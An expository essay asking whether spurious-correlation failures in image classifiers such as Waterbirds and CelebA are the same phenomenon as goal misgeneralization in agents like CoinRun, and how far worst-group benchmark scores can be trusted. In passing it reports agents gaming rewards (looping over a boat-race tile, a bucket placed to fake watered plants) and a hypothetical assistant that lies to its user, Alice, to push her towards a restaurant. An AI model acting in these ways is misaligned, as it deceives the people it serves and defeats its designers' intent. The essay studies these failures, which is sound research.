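In this picture, the similarity to classifiers is unusually close, because the last layer of an image classifier does the same arithmetic. It computes a weighted total of features for each possible label, and the classifier gives the label with the highest total. A weight on water in the bird task and a weight on apparent success in a language model are the same kind of quantity, and the same kind of flaw in the training data can produce both. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which develops a method for choosing the most useful ties, also treats the theories as related, citing the tie-training analysis and *Invariant Risk Minimization* together as explanations of how training data produce unstable predictors.

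But the same cause can produce different kinds of failure. Causal confusion can make an agent incompetent or misdirected, depending on what it is confused about. An agent that wrongly believes a bridge will hold its weight may fall into the river even though its goal is good. The simplified picture does not represent beliefs separately, so it cannot distinguish an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end of the level from one that wants the coin and wrongly believes that coins are always there. The researchers behind tie training acknowledge that training could change a real network's beliefs or how it represents features, not just its weights.

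The connection is most direct when a predictor supplies an agent's goal. Engineers often train a reward model to predict which behavior people prefer, and then train an agent to get high scores from it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* examines reward models that made very few errors on ordinary test data but failed in unfamiliar situations, and agents trained to maximize their scores performed poorly. Such a reward model is close to an ordinary classifier that relies on a spuriously correlated feature, and the agent learns to pursue that feature. Viewed from the agent alone, the fault is a badly specified reward, but it began as the sort of error in the reward model that a worst-group benchmark could have caught.

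### Two cues that disagree

Even if no classifier has a goal, the benchmarks might be a better model of goal misgeneralization than other robustness tests. In a corruption test, researchers blur the images, add noise or change the contrast, and record how far accuracy falls. The damage makes the intended feature harder to see, but it does not give the network another feature that used to give the right answer. In their slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a failure of capability with this sort of change. They alter the contrast of what the CoinRun agent observes, and distinguish this from moving the coin.

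Tests of out-of-distribution detection give even less direct evidence of wrong-goal pursuit. They measure whether a model can recognize that an input is unlike its training data, for instance by reporting low confidence. That ability could help an agent stop and ask before it does harm, but the tests don't measure what the agent would do if it continued.

Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST have the same structure as the moved-coin test. During training, two cues both predict success. In some test examples they point to different answers, and the model's answer shows which cue had more influence. The comparison applies only to benchmarks with a known second cue. FMoW, the satellite task in which accuracy fell sharply on later images of Africa, has none, so in this respect it is more like a corruption test.

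A two-class task also makes it hard to tell why a network made an error, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If a network calls a waterbird on land a landbird, it may have followed the background, or it may have failed to recognize the bird and guessed. With the five classes in Garg and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, errors from guessing would be spread over four wrong classes, whereas errors from following the color would all fall in one. A table of which wrong answers the network gave would therefore be better evidence of a proxy than worst-group accuracy.

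In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the design to agents. They started from the groups of Sagawa and colleagues but replaced the label with a choice of tool. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which it can run code. In one version, they put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index entry in front of every factual question, then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without the tag. On a set of school-level problems that were not in the training data, the model searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it.

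The model's accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test of final answers would have given little sign that anything was wrong. The experiment shows that a cue like the one in Waterbirds can control the steps an agent takes to reach an answer. It is weaker evidence of a wrong goal, because the model still tried to solve the mathematics problem and usually succeeded.

Some misalignment research now routinely includes classifiers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a sentiment task and also scores models for misalignment based on their answers to open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. For the sentiment task, the researchers used restaurant reviews for training and removed every positive review that did not mention the ambiance and every negative one that did. In the remaining reviews, mentions of ambiance always coincide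 with positive sentiment, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end in CoinRun's training levels. This dataset meets the definition's requirement of equal training scores better than Waterbirds does. The study is evidence that some specialists find it useful to study the two problems together, but not that the problems are the same.

### Were these the nearest tests available?

Before the CoinRun experiments with the moved coin, AI safety already had a benchmark that was arguably closer to a test for goal misgeneralization than worst-group benchmarks were. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small worlds, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Every world has a reward that the agent receives and a separate performance function that it never observes. The performance function measures "what we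 actually want the agent to do" (DeepMind, 2017).

The tests in "AI Safety Gridworlds" appear much closer to the safety concern than a set of bird pictures, because they involve agents that take many actions in a row, and the score compares what the agents do with what their designers wanted. Leike and colleagues found agents competently doing the wrong thing. In a boat race, the agent received 3 points each time it entered an arrow tile in the right direction, and it learned to go back and forth over one tile instead of completing laps. In another world, it learned to put a bucket over its head so that dried-out tomato plants would look watered.

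But in those worlds the reward was wrong. Leike and colleagues call them specification problems, meaning that the reward and the performance function differ. The boat agent did what its training had rewarded. Goal misgeneralization requires a correct reward, so one has to look for it among the worlds they class as robustness problems, where the reward and the performance function are identical.

Only one of these is specifically about a difference between training and testing. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which is one cell higher or lower in the test than in training. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, but the two kinds of agent that Leike and colleagues trained averaged −72.5 and −78.5. Their failure was one of capability, since they behaved erratically, for example by running straight into the lava or bumping into the same wall until time ran out. An agent that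 ran into the lava might have been repeating a memorized route, but the world contains no second destination that it could have learned to prefer, so even a more capable agent could not have shown the coin agent's fault there.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the experiments with language models and got a similar result. They converted the worlds to text and tested four models, none among the strongest of that year, without telling them the objective. In the lava world, all four averaged below zero when a score of about 40 was possible. One, GPT-5-mini, moved up into the lava after wrongly reasoning that it was lined up with the gap.

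Çağatan and Zhao's results also show that a hidden performance function is not enough to identify an agent's goal. In an environment that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, a version of the Qwen3 model got an almost perfect hidden score. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch-off tile for an object to collect and had walked into it on purpose. It scored well for a reason unrelated to accepting interruption, just as a classifier can label a gull correctly because of the sea behind it.

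The worst-group benchmarks were therefore closer to goal misgeneralization than the gridworlds in how the failure arises, but less close in the kind of system tested. In the benchmarks, a model trained on mostly correct labels can learn a proxy, and the test then separates the proxy from the intended feature. The gridworlds had agents that could pursue something over many steps. The CoinRun experiments with the moved coin had both this kind of failure and this kind of agent.

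## The case that it is a different phenomenon

The case for treating the two failures as different phenomena starts from the difference between a series of actions and a single answer. The agent that runs past the coin makes a long series of moves that together take it to the end of the level, while a classifier that calls a gull a landbird gives one answer, which has no effect on the next photograph. Supporters of this view don't all draw the line between the two in the same place.

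### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues included the contrast in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. They adapted a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) for judging from behavior alone whether a system is pursuing a goal. The method compares a description of the system as a device, which lists its response to each input, with a description of it as an agent, which names the function it optimizes. Both descriptions may fit the same system, so an observer asks which one makes the observed behavior more probable.

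Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the record of one run of the system. The definition compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = the sum over all reward functions R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_dev(τ) = the sum over all devices d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing the reward R would produce the trajectory, and p(τ | d) is the probability that the device d would. The weights η(R) and η(d) express how plausible each reward or device is before anyone has watched the system. A trained policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there:

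p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In words, the system does badly at the intended task, and its behavior looks more like pursuit of some reward than a set of fixed responses.

Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a 20 by 20 grid, using paths they generated by rule instead of by training an agent. Some paths took the shortest route to the square where the goal used to be. Others wandered at random, following a memorized route if they crossed one. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that the first kind of path came from an agent, and 0.0674 for the second. The definition can therefore separate the two failures when the possible goals are just squares on a grid. For CoinRun, they proposed a likely goal and checked it with further experiments, but didn't calculate the two probabilities.

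The comparison tends to end in a tie for a classifier, whose trajectory is one photograph and one label. For any rule that assigns labels to photographs, there is a reward that equals 1 whenever the label agrees with the rule, and a system that maximizes this reward gives the same answers as the rule. If the observer finds the reward and the rule equally plausible, p_agt and p_dev are equal. On the grid, however, a single destination explains the moves from every starting square, which a short list of fixed responses cannot do. Langosco and colleagues do not apply the comparison to a classifier, but the tie fits their reason for studying reinforcement learning. They write that capabilities in reinforcement learning roughly correspond to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding the reward. A set of bird photographs does not respond to anything the classifier does,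 so capabilities in this sense have no clear counterpart in a classifier.

A tie is weak evidence that the classifier's failure is a different phenomenon, because it means only that this method cannot determine whether the classifier has a goal. Langosco and colleagues themselves describe both failures as "competent misgeneralization", and the broader definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* covers any learned function.

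Neither definition depends on finding a goal inside the system, and neither is stricter in every respect. *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, while Langosco and colleagues do not. An agent that could no longer recognize coins but still ran skillfully to the end of the level would meet the definition based on agents and devices, but it might not meet the one in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Restricting the term to agents therefore doesn't guarantee that every case it covers is a failure of goals rather than ability.

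### A goal that a system searches with

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a stricter definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well by an objective it represents explicitly. Behavior that achieves something is not enough, so a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. According to the paper, training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but they too "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization".

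"Risks from Learned Optimization" introduced the term "inner alignment" and originally applied it only to systems that search. The problem is to make the objective of a learned search match the training objective. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red. If the agent has learned to search for routes to red things, it will reliably navigate to red objects in a maze where the doors are blue. A classifier that relies on the background does not search, so by this definition it cannot have an inner alignment problem, however closely its mistake resembles the agent's.

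Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect search in some trained systems and not in others. Suppose that an environment contains N situations and that each needs its own way of acting. Let P be the total amount of optimization done in training, x the amount that the trained system does for itself whenever it runs, and f(x) the share of P needed to produce a system that can do this. The optimization available for each situation is then:

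(P − f(x)) / N + x

The training effort that remains after f(x) is divided among all N situations, but the system's own search applies in full to whichever situation it is in. As N grows, each situation's share of the training effort shrinks, and a system that searches becomes the better choice. The paper presents this as a toy model and mentions chess as a task where good play may require search. Bird photographs also vary widely, but one procedure, looking at the bird, works for all of them. By this reasoning, adding a search process to a bird classifier would do little to improve it.

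The argument about the misclassified panda in the comments on *2-D Robustness* also relied on the view that a classifier contains no search. When the questioner asked why the classifier had not failed in its objective, the reply was that it might be a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. Training had minimized a loss, fragile features of the pictures helped lower it, and the loss did not penalize their use. On this account, any fault other than a lack of capability lies in what the trainers optimized, and the classifier has no objective of its own that could be wrong. This account fits the original Colored MNIST, where training accuracy favored the proxy, better than it fits Waterbirds.

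The discussion then turned to a clearer case of failed ability, a robot that plans by searching for movements that score well on a reward its engineers wrote. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may be too hard, so the robot scores badly on that reward. For toy examples, the commenter linked to *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control* (Jain, Chan and colleagues, 2021), which covers robots that plan over a shortened period. The robot's reward and search are separate pieces of software, so an engineer can inspect both and find that the search is at fault. A trained classifier's weights are not divided into a reward and a search.

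The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues used is a feedforward network with no memory. It takes the current frame of the game and returns the next move, so on its own it is much like an image classifier whose labels are moves. They write that goal misgeneralization can occur without learned search and that their work does not demonstrate any such search. If having a goal requires search, nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, has a goal.

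A defender of the strict view could accept this, since Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems more advanced than those of 2019. But the distinction is then between systems that search and systems that don't, and the coin agent may well be in the same category as the bird classifier. Hubinger and colleagues are also cautious about this distinction. They worry about search because it seems likely to produce coherent behavior towards some objective, but they concede in a footnote that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. They also note that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one.

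### What behavior leaves open

The questioner in the panda discussion did not accept the robot example either. If the robot's objective is to maximize reward, why is its failure not a failure of objective? The doubt has a mathematical basis, and the commenter who had proposed the robot acknowledged it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. They represented a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

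p(R) = π

The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can return the same policy whatever the reward is. A person who loses every game of chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be a good player who is losing on purpose.

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They construct three:

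- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π would do and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward turned negative

Any of these absurd explanations takes little more to write down than π itself. A sensible explanation also has a reversed version of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. More observation would not solve the problem, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the first theorem, because it depends on using what the paper calls a reasonable programming language and on the conjecture that sensible explanations are more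 complex than the absurd ones.

The theorem concerns policies in general, so it applies to trained agents as well as people. One can describe the CoinRun agent as wanting to reach the right-hand end of the level and being skilled at it, or as wanting the coin and being poor at finding it, because it always heads for the place where coins used to be. Its moves fit both descriptions. Similarly, one can describe a classifier that relies on the background as a good classifier of backgrounds or a poor classifier of birds. This ambiguity makes it hard to attribute a wrong goal to a classifier, but it cannot be a reason to treat classifiers differently from agents, since it applies to both.

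The comparison of agents and devices avoids the problem by making assumptions. In the grid test, Langosco and colleagues assumed that an agent moves towards its goal apart from some random errors. They considered only squares on the grid as goals, which excluded "wanting to do whatever it does". Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them. The assumptions in the grid test are easy to accept, but it is harder to say which rewards should be considered for a video game, and Langosco and colleagues mention this as a limitation.

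Two axes of robustness can still be used despite the theorem, which rules out dividing behavior into a planner and a reward only when there is no further information. People usually have some, and with a model they can get more by experimenting with fine-tuning or prompting. Armstrong and Mindermann take a similar view of everyday judgments about other people's aims and mistakes. People often agree on these judgments, so they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

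This is a good defense of the distinction between ability and goal, but it also applies to classifiers. Researchers can fine-tune a bird classifier at least as easily as a game-playing agent, and the results bear on the same question.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and it finds problems both in methods that watch behavior and in methods that examine a system's internal workings. If that is right, no measurement could establish that the coin agent has a goal and the bird classifier lacks one. Researchers would have to decide whether to describe a system as having a goal by how useful that description is, for example in predicting what the system will do next. Saying that the agent wants to reach the right-hand end predicts its moves in levels nobody has tried yet. Saying that a network wants to classify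 the background predicts its labels if it uses only the background, but this adds nothing to saying that the network uses the background.

### One wrong label and many wrong steps

The remaining argument, which holds whatever a goal is, is that an agent can take many steps towards a very bad outcome, whereas a wrong label is a single error. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, for example, an agent moved through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training it often had a partner program that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

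For the test, the researchers replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skillfully past the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to notice that something was wrong. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, but this one scored far below zero because it could navigate and imitate.

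Langosco and colleagues write that an agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states", citing *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). That paper mathematically models a world with limited resources, in which a person cares about several features of the world and a machine's reward covers only some of them. It establishes the conditions under which optimizing the incomplete reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

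The theorem supports the argument only indirectly, because it concerns a reward that was incomplete from the start, and goal misgeneralization can happen with a correct reward. It also assumes optimization that never stops. No agent in these experiments comes close to that, but a classifier is even further from it because it gives one answer and stops.

Systems that are not agents can also do worse than chance, as the ordinarily trained network did on the original Colored MNIST test. The cause is much the same as with the anti-expert. A cue that pointed to the right answer in training points to the wrong one in the test, so a system that follows it does worse than one that ignores it. A score below chance is therefore evidence that a system is following a misleading cue, whether or not it is an agent.

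An agent's errors can build on one another. Each action affects the situation it faces next, so a consistent tendency can carry it far from where it should be. A classifier's errors can also be consistent, and the total harm could be large if, for example, a network that detects rulers instead of tumors missed the tumors in many photographs without rulers. But missing one tumor does not make the next photograph harder to classify, unless the network's answers affect what it sees later.

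More capable agents could also resist correction. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants whenever its user, Alice, wanted to see friends. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The assistant urges her to go to the restaurant anyway and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the virus. A bird classifier gains nothing by changing people's beliefs, and testing it on enough images of waterbirds on land exposes its mistakes.

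Tests of advanced agents may be harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, since a system with other objectives may behave well because it is useful to do so. It also describes the existing evidence of deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. If such systems arise, a classifier's high worst-group score would be a poor guide to how far to trust a similar score for them. But the coin agent, like the classifier, does not hide anything or argue with anyone, so this difference separates possible future agents from both the classifier and the agents in the experiments.

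Errors with different stakes can come from the same mechanism. Suppose someone ran the CoinRun network on a folder of saved frames and compared its chosen moves with the moves that lead to the coin. It would make errors on the frames where the coin is in an unusual place, but those errors would have no consequences. The same network with the same weights would run past the coin if it were connected to the game. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which is probably why its moves form a route, but the consequences of its errors depend on what it is connected to.

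One part of the CoinRun agent, its critic, resembles an ordinary predictor. The critic estimates from a frame how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the agent's choice of moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Worst-group benchmarks test for this kind of error in classifiers, and here it occurred inside the standard example of a wrong-goal agent.

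However, the agent's moves did not simply follow from the critic's error. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. A benchmark for predictors could have detected the critic's reliance on the end of the level, but anyone who used that result to predict the agent's behavior would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

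## The case that the score alone cannot tell

A low worst-group score is not always evidence that a network relied on the misleading cue, though both sides of the dispute over goals usually treat it that way. The score only counts errors, and a network can misclassify waterbirds on land for reasons that have little to do with the land, such as imbalanced training data. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found such large imbalances in four standard datasets that they ended by asking whether the benchmarks express "a real problem". Any part of a low score that has other causes is not evidence of a wrong goal, under any definition of a goal.

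### Fifty-six waterbirds on land

The ordinarily trained network that scored 60.0% in its worst group on Waterbirds made no mistakes on the 56 waterbirds on land in its training set. One explanation for its mistakes on new ones is that 56 images are too few, so the network memorized them instead of learning what they have in common.

Sagawa and colleagues found signs of this even in a network that they trained with group DRO and a strong penalty on large weights. Its accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest. They then added a term to each group's loss:

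C / √n

Here n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant set by tuning. The term is about eight times as large for 56 images as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. Since the term depends only on group size, some of the earlier error probably came from the group being small.

Rarity does not fully replace the proxy explanation. A waterbird looks the same on land as on water, so a network that relied only on the bird could learn from the 1,057 training images of waterbirds on water. The scarcity of waterbirds on land would then hardly matter.

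An experiment by Idrissi and colleagues supports this objection. They randomly discarded training images until every group was as small as the smallest, which left 224 images for Waterbirds, 56 per group. After training on these images, a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group. So 56 images of waterbirds on land can be enough, provided the other groups do not outnumber them. But discarding images also evened out the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, so the result does not show which imbalance had lowered worst-group accuracy.

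### One method, scores from 6.7% to 85.5%

The worst-group score from ordinary training depends heavily on the training settings. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Waterbirds in three ways, minimizing the average loss each time.

| Settings | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 epochs | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
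| One epoch | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |

On CelebA the corresponding test scores for the worst group were 41.1%, 37.8% and 25.0%.

Of the three networks, the one that stopped after one epoch comes closest to the background-only rule, which scores 0% and 95.0%. It did about equally badly on the rare images in training and in the test, so it had not memorized them. The standard network had memorized the rare training images, and its test errors came from failing to generalize. Someone who saw only the scores of 6.7% and 60.0% could tell that one network did worse, but not that the two had failed in different ways.

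Ordinary training can also score higher. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in a smaller search by Sagawa and colleagues.

These differences are compatible with the networks relying on a proxy, since networks may rely on the background more in some settings than in others. But the differences make it risky to treat any one of these numbers as a measure of how strongly Waterbirds biases a network toward using the background.

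### Why CelebA is the more doubtful case

Only 14.9% of the CelebA training portraits show blond people. A network that has learned how rare blond hair is in the data will predict "blond" only on stronger evidence, so it will miss some blond people of either gender. This class imbalance lowers accuracy for blond men whether or not the network uses gender.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separated the two influences mathematically and then trained over 10,000 models, using 20 methods and 12 datasets. Let y be the label, x the input, x_core the core feature and a the attribute that may act as a cue, such as gender. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a label given the input is:

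P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the core feature, the second is the evidence from the cue, and P(y) is how common the label is. A network may call a blond man "not blond" because of the second factor, P(y), or both.

The datasets differ in which influence is stronger. Yang and colleagues measured the link between cue and label on a scale from 0, where the two are independent, to 1, where one determines the other. Waterbirds scored 0.67 and CelebA only 0.11. Label imbalance is greater in CelebA, where the common label's share exceeds the rare label's by 70 percentage points, compared with 54 in Waterbirds.

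The CelebA group counts make it possible to separate the two influences. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 1 to 3 for women and 1 to 48 for men. Giving blond and non-blond portraits equal total weight, regardless of gender, multiplies both odds by 5.7, to nearly 2 to 1 for women and about 1 to 8 for men. The odds for women are still 15 times those for men, so balancing the classes removes the effect of the rare label but not the link with gender.

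Yang and colleagues found that drawing equal numbers from the two classes raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1%. On Waterbirds it rose only from 69.1% to 70.0%, well within the variation between runs. Balancing the classes therefore removed much of the shortfall on CelebA, even though the link with gender was as strong as before. This is good evidence that ordinary CelebA scores overstate reliance on gender, but it gives no reason to suspect that Waterbirds scores overstate reliance on the background.

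Balancing the groups can also work about as well as specialized methods. When Idrissi and colleagues cut all groups to equal size, they got 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while group DRO got 87.1% and 86.9%. These differences are within the margin of error. But on MultiNLI, the task with contradictory sentences, group DRO got 78.0% and equal groups only 68.9%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the negation words are too mild a cue to justify discarding so much data. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one, so a classifier has to learn other features anyway, and cutting the groups to equal size leaves only about 9,000 of 206,175 examples.

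Balancing the data can raise the score even when a spurious correlation is not the main problem, so a higher score does not establish that the network was using the cue. Yang and colleagues kept the features from ordinary training and trained only the final classifier on balanced data. The worst-group score rose by 8.1 points on datasets where a spurious correlation was the main problem, but by 11.9 points where the main problem was class imbalance.

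### Wrong labels and unfamiliar examples

Some apparent errors on Waterbirds are correct answers, because the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), who credit earlier researchers with finding the mislabeling, corrected the labels in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. The worst-group accuracy of group DRO then rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, so its worst-group error rate fell by more than a third.

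Such labels are a particular problem because they can produce errors that look like reliance on the background. If one of these birds appears on land, a network that correctly identifies it as a landbird is marked wrong, and the error falls in the group where reliance on the background should cause errors. If the same bird appears on water, a network that follows the background is marked right. Still, a correction of a few points matters mainly for comparing good methods and could hardly account for an error rate of 40%.

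The score also depends on which examples make up a group. Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group of Colored MNIST so that its digits were upright in training but rotated by 90 degrees in the test. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.9% for group DRO and from 73.3% to 42.9% for LISA, a method that blends training images. The rotation made the digits harder to read without changing the color cue, although a network that can't read a digit may fall back on its color.

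In an altered version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's score fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. This may be partly because glasses had become a cue, since every man with glasses in the altered training set had non-blond hair. The low score would then reflect reliance on a proxy other than gender, which defines the groups.

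### Choosing which model to score

Training produces many versions of a network, with different settings and stopping times, and researchers must choose one to test. In most papers, they choose the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points depending on the method, and by 15.6 points for ordinary training. A published score therefore reflects what researchers knew about the groups when they picked the model, as well as what the model had learned.

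Group labels may not be essential for this choice. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules with the best choice possible in hindsight. On six datasets, choosing by average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below that of the best choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worse-classified label, which requires no knowledge of the groups, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. On CelebA the gaps were 18.6 and 5.0 points.

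A model can also gain worst-group accuracy by losing precision, which is the share of its answers of one kind that are right. For example, its precision for the label "blond" is the share of people it calls blond who really are. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision for the label where precision was lowest.

In an invented example, 149 of 1,000 portraits show blond people. One model recognizes 60% of the blond people and wrongly labels 1% of the others blond. It applies the label to about 98 people, and 91% of those labels are right. A second model recognizes 90% of the blond people but wrongly labels 10% of the others blond, so its precision is only 61%. An engineer could turn the first model into something like the second by lowering the threshold for answering "blond". The worst-group score might rise a great deal without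 any change to the features inside the network.

### Failures that a good score hides

Scores can also err in the other direction. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on data from a new setting too. Researchers have often taken this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a model that gained accuracy from a misleading cue should lose accuracy where the cue fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pattern can result from pooling different kinds of test examples.

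Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. A new model raises accuracy from 60% to 90% on 400 of them and lowers it from 70% to 60% on the other 600. Overall accuracy rises from 66% to 72%, although the new model does worse on the larger group.

Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method, OODSelect, that searches standard test sets for subsets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. It found subsets whose examples have something recognizable in common, and some contained more than half of the test set. A search designed to find such subsets will tend to find some, so their existence alone is weak evidence, but their size and coherence are harder to attribute to chance.

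Worst-group accuracy can show that a model does badly on a whole group, but it can miss failures on part of a group because each group's score is an average. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the usual CelebA test, which did not show how badly the method could do on blond men with glasses.

### Eight images to learn from

Most of these difficulties get worse when data are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five correction methods with little data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. In most of their datasets, each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The tasks included recognizing smiles in portraits with a misleading watermark and finding cancer in tissue images whose color depended on the hospital.

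Before correction, most of the networks classified every training image correctly, but several scored below 10% in their worst test group. When a rare group has only two validation images, its validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so Delzer and Bender call model selection under these conditions "inherently unreliable". Some methods did better with estimated group labels than with the true ones, probably because of this noise in model selection.

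The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It alters a training image until the network changes its answer, and a judge decides whether the altered image belongs to the other class. If not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The method gave the highest average over the four groups in six of nine settings. The judge in the experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, which a real project might not have.

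Two of the results show that worst-group accuracy can be a poor summary of a correction's effect. On one version of the smile task, group DRO raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.3% to 56.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8%. With 4,850 test images in each group, that drop is too large to be due to the choice of test images.

The other result comes from Squares, an artificial dataset in which the class depends on the brightness of a small red square and the misleading cue is the brightness of the background. Delzer and Bender applied last-layer retraining, with estimated group labels, to a network trained on an uneven version of the data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 12.0% to 45.2%, but the correction mostly moved errors from one group to another. The average over the groups rose only from 68.1% to 68.8%, and the worst group was now one of the common ones.

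### Changing the cue and nothing else

Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that these are faults of a summary number, and that better experiments can isolate reliance on a cue. One approach is to train a comparison network on data in which the cue is unrelated to the label. The run on 224 Waterbirds images did this, using as few waterbirds on land as ordinary training but removing the link between bird and scene. It scored 89.1%, 3.6 points above the best ordinary training in the same study. That gap probably underestimates the harm from the link, because the comparison network had less than a twentieth of the images.

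A more direct approach is to show a network the same example twice, changing only the suspected cue. Waterbirds suits this because its birds are cut-outs, so a tester can paste the same bird onto both kinds of scene. The experiment in which a language model chose between web search and code used the same idea, presenting mathematics problems with and without a meaningless tag.

The comparison is clearest in Squares, because two brightness values describe everything that matters in an image. Delzer and Bender generated images with every combination of the two and plotted the network's answers. For the version of the data in which each class had a rare group, the answer depended almost entirely on the background rather than the red square. Such a plot shows directly what the network responds to, so rare groups and wrong labels cannot explain the result away.

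Cues in natural photographs are harder to isolate. No one can change the gender of the person in a portrait without changing anything else, and editing the portrait with an image generator may also change the hair. Paired tests are therefore most convincing when the cue is easy to separate from the rest of the image, and someone must still suspect the cue before testing for it.

### Two models that both score 60%

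Suppose testers cut 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds out of photos and paste each onto one land scene and one water scene. They then test two models on the 200 pairs of images.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on water | 98% | 60% |
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 75% | 98% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 60% |
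| Pairs where the answer follows the scene | 62 | 3 |
| Pairs where the answer goes against the scene | 0 | 3 |

An answer follows the scene if the model says "landbird" when the bird is on land and "waterbird" when the same bird is on water. A simple measure of reliance is:

Cue effect = (pairs that follow the scene − pairs that go against it) / all pairs

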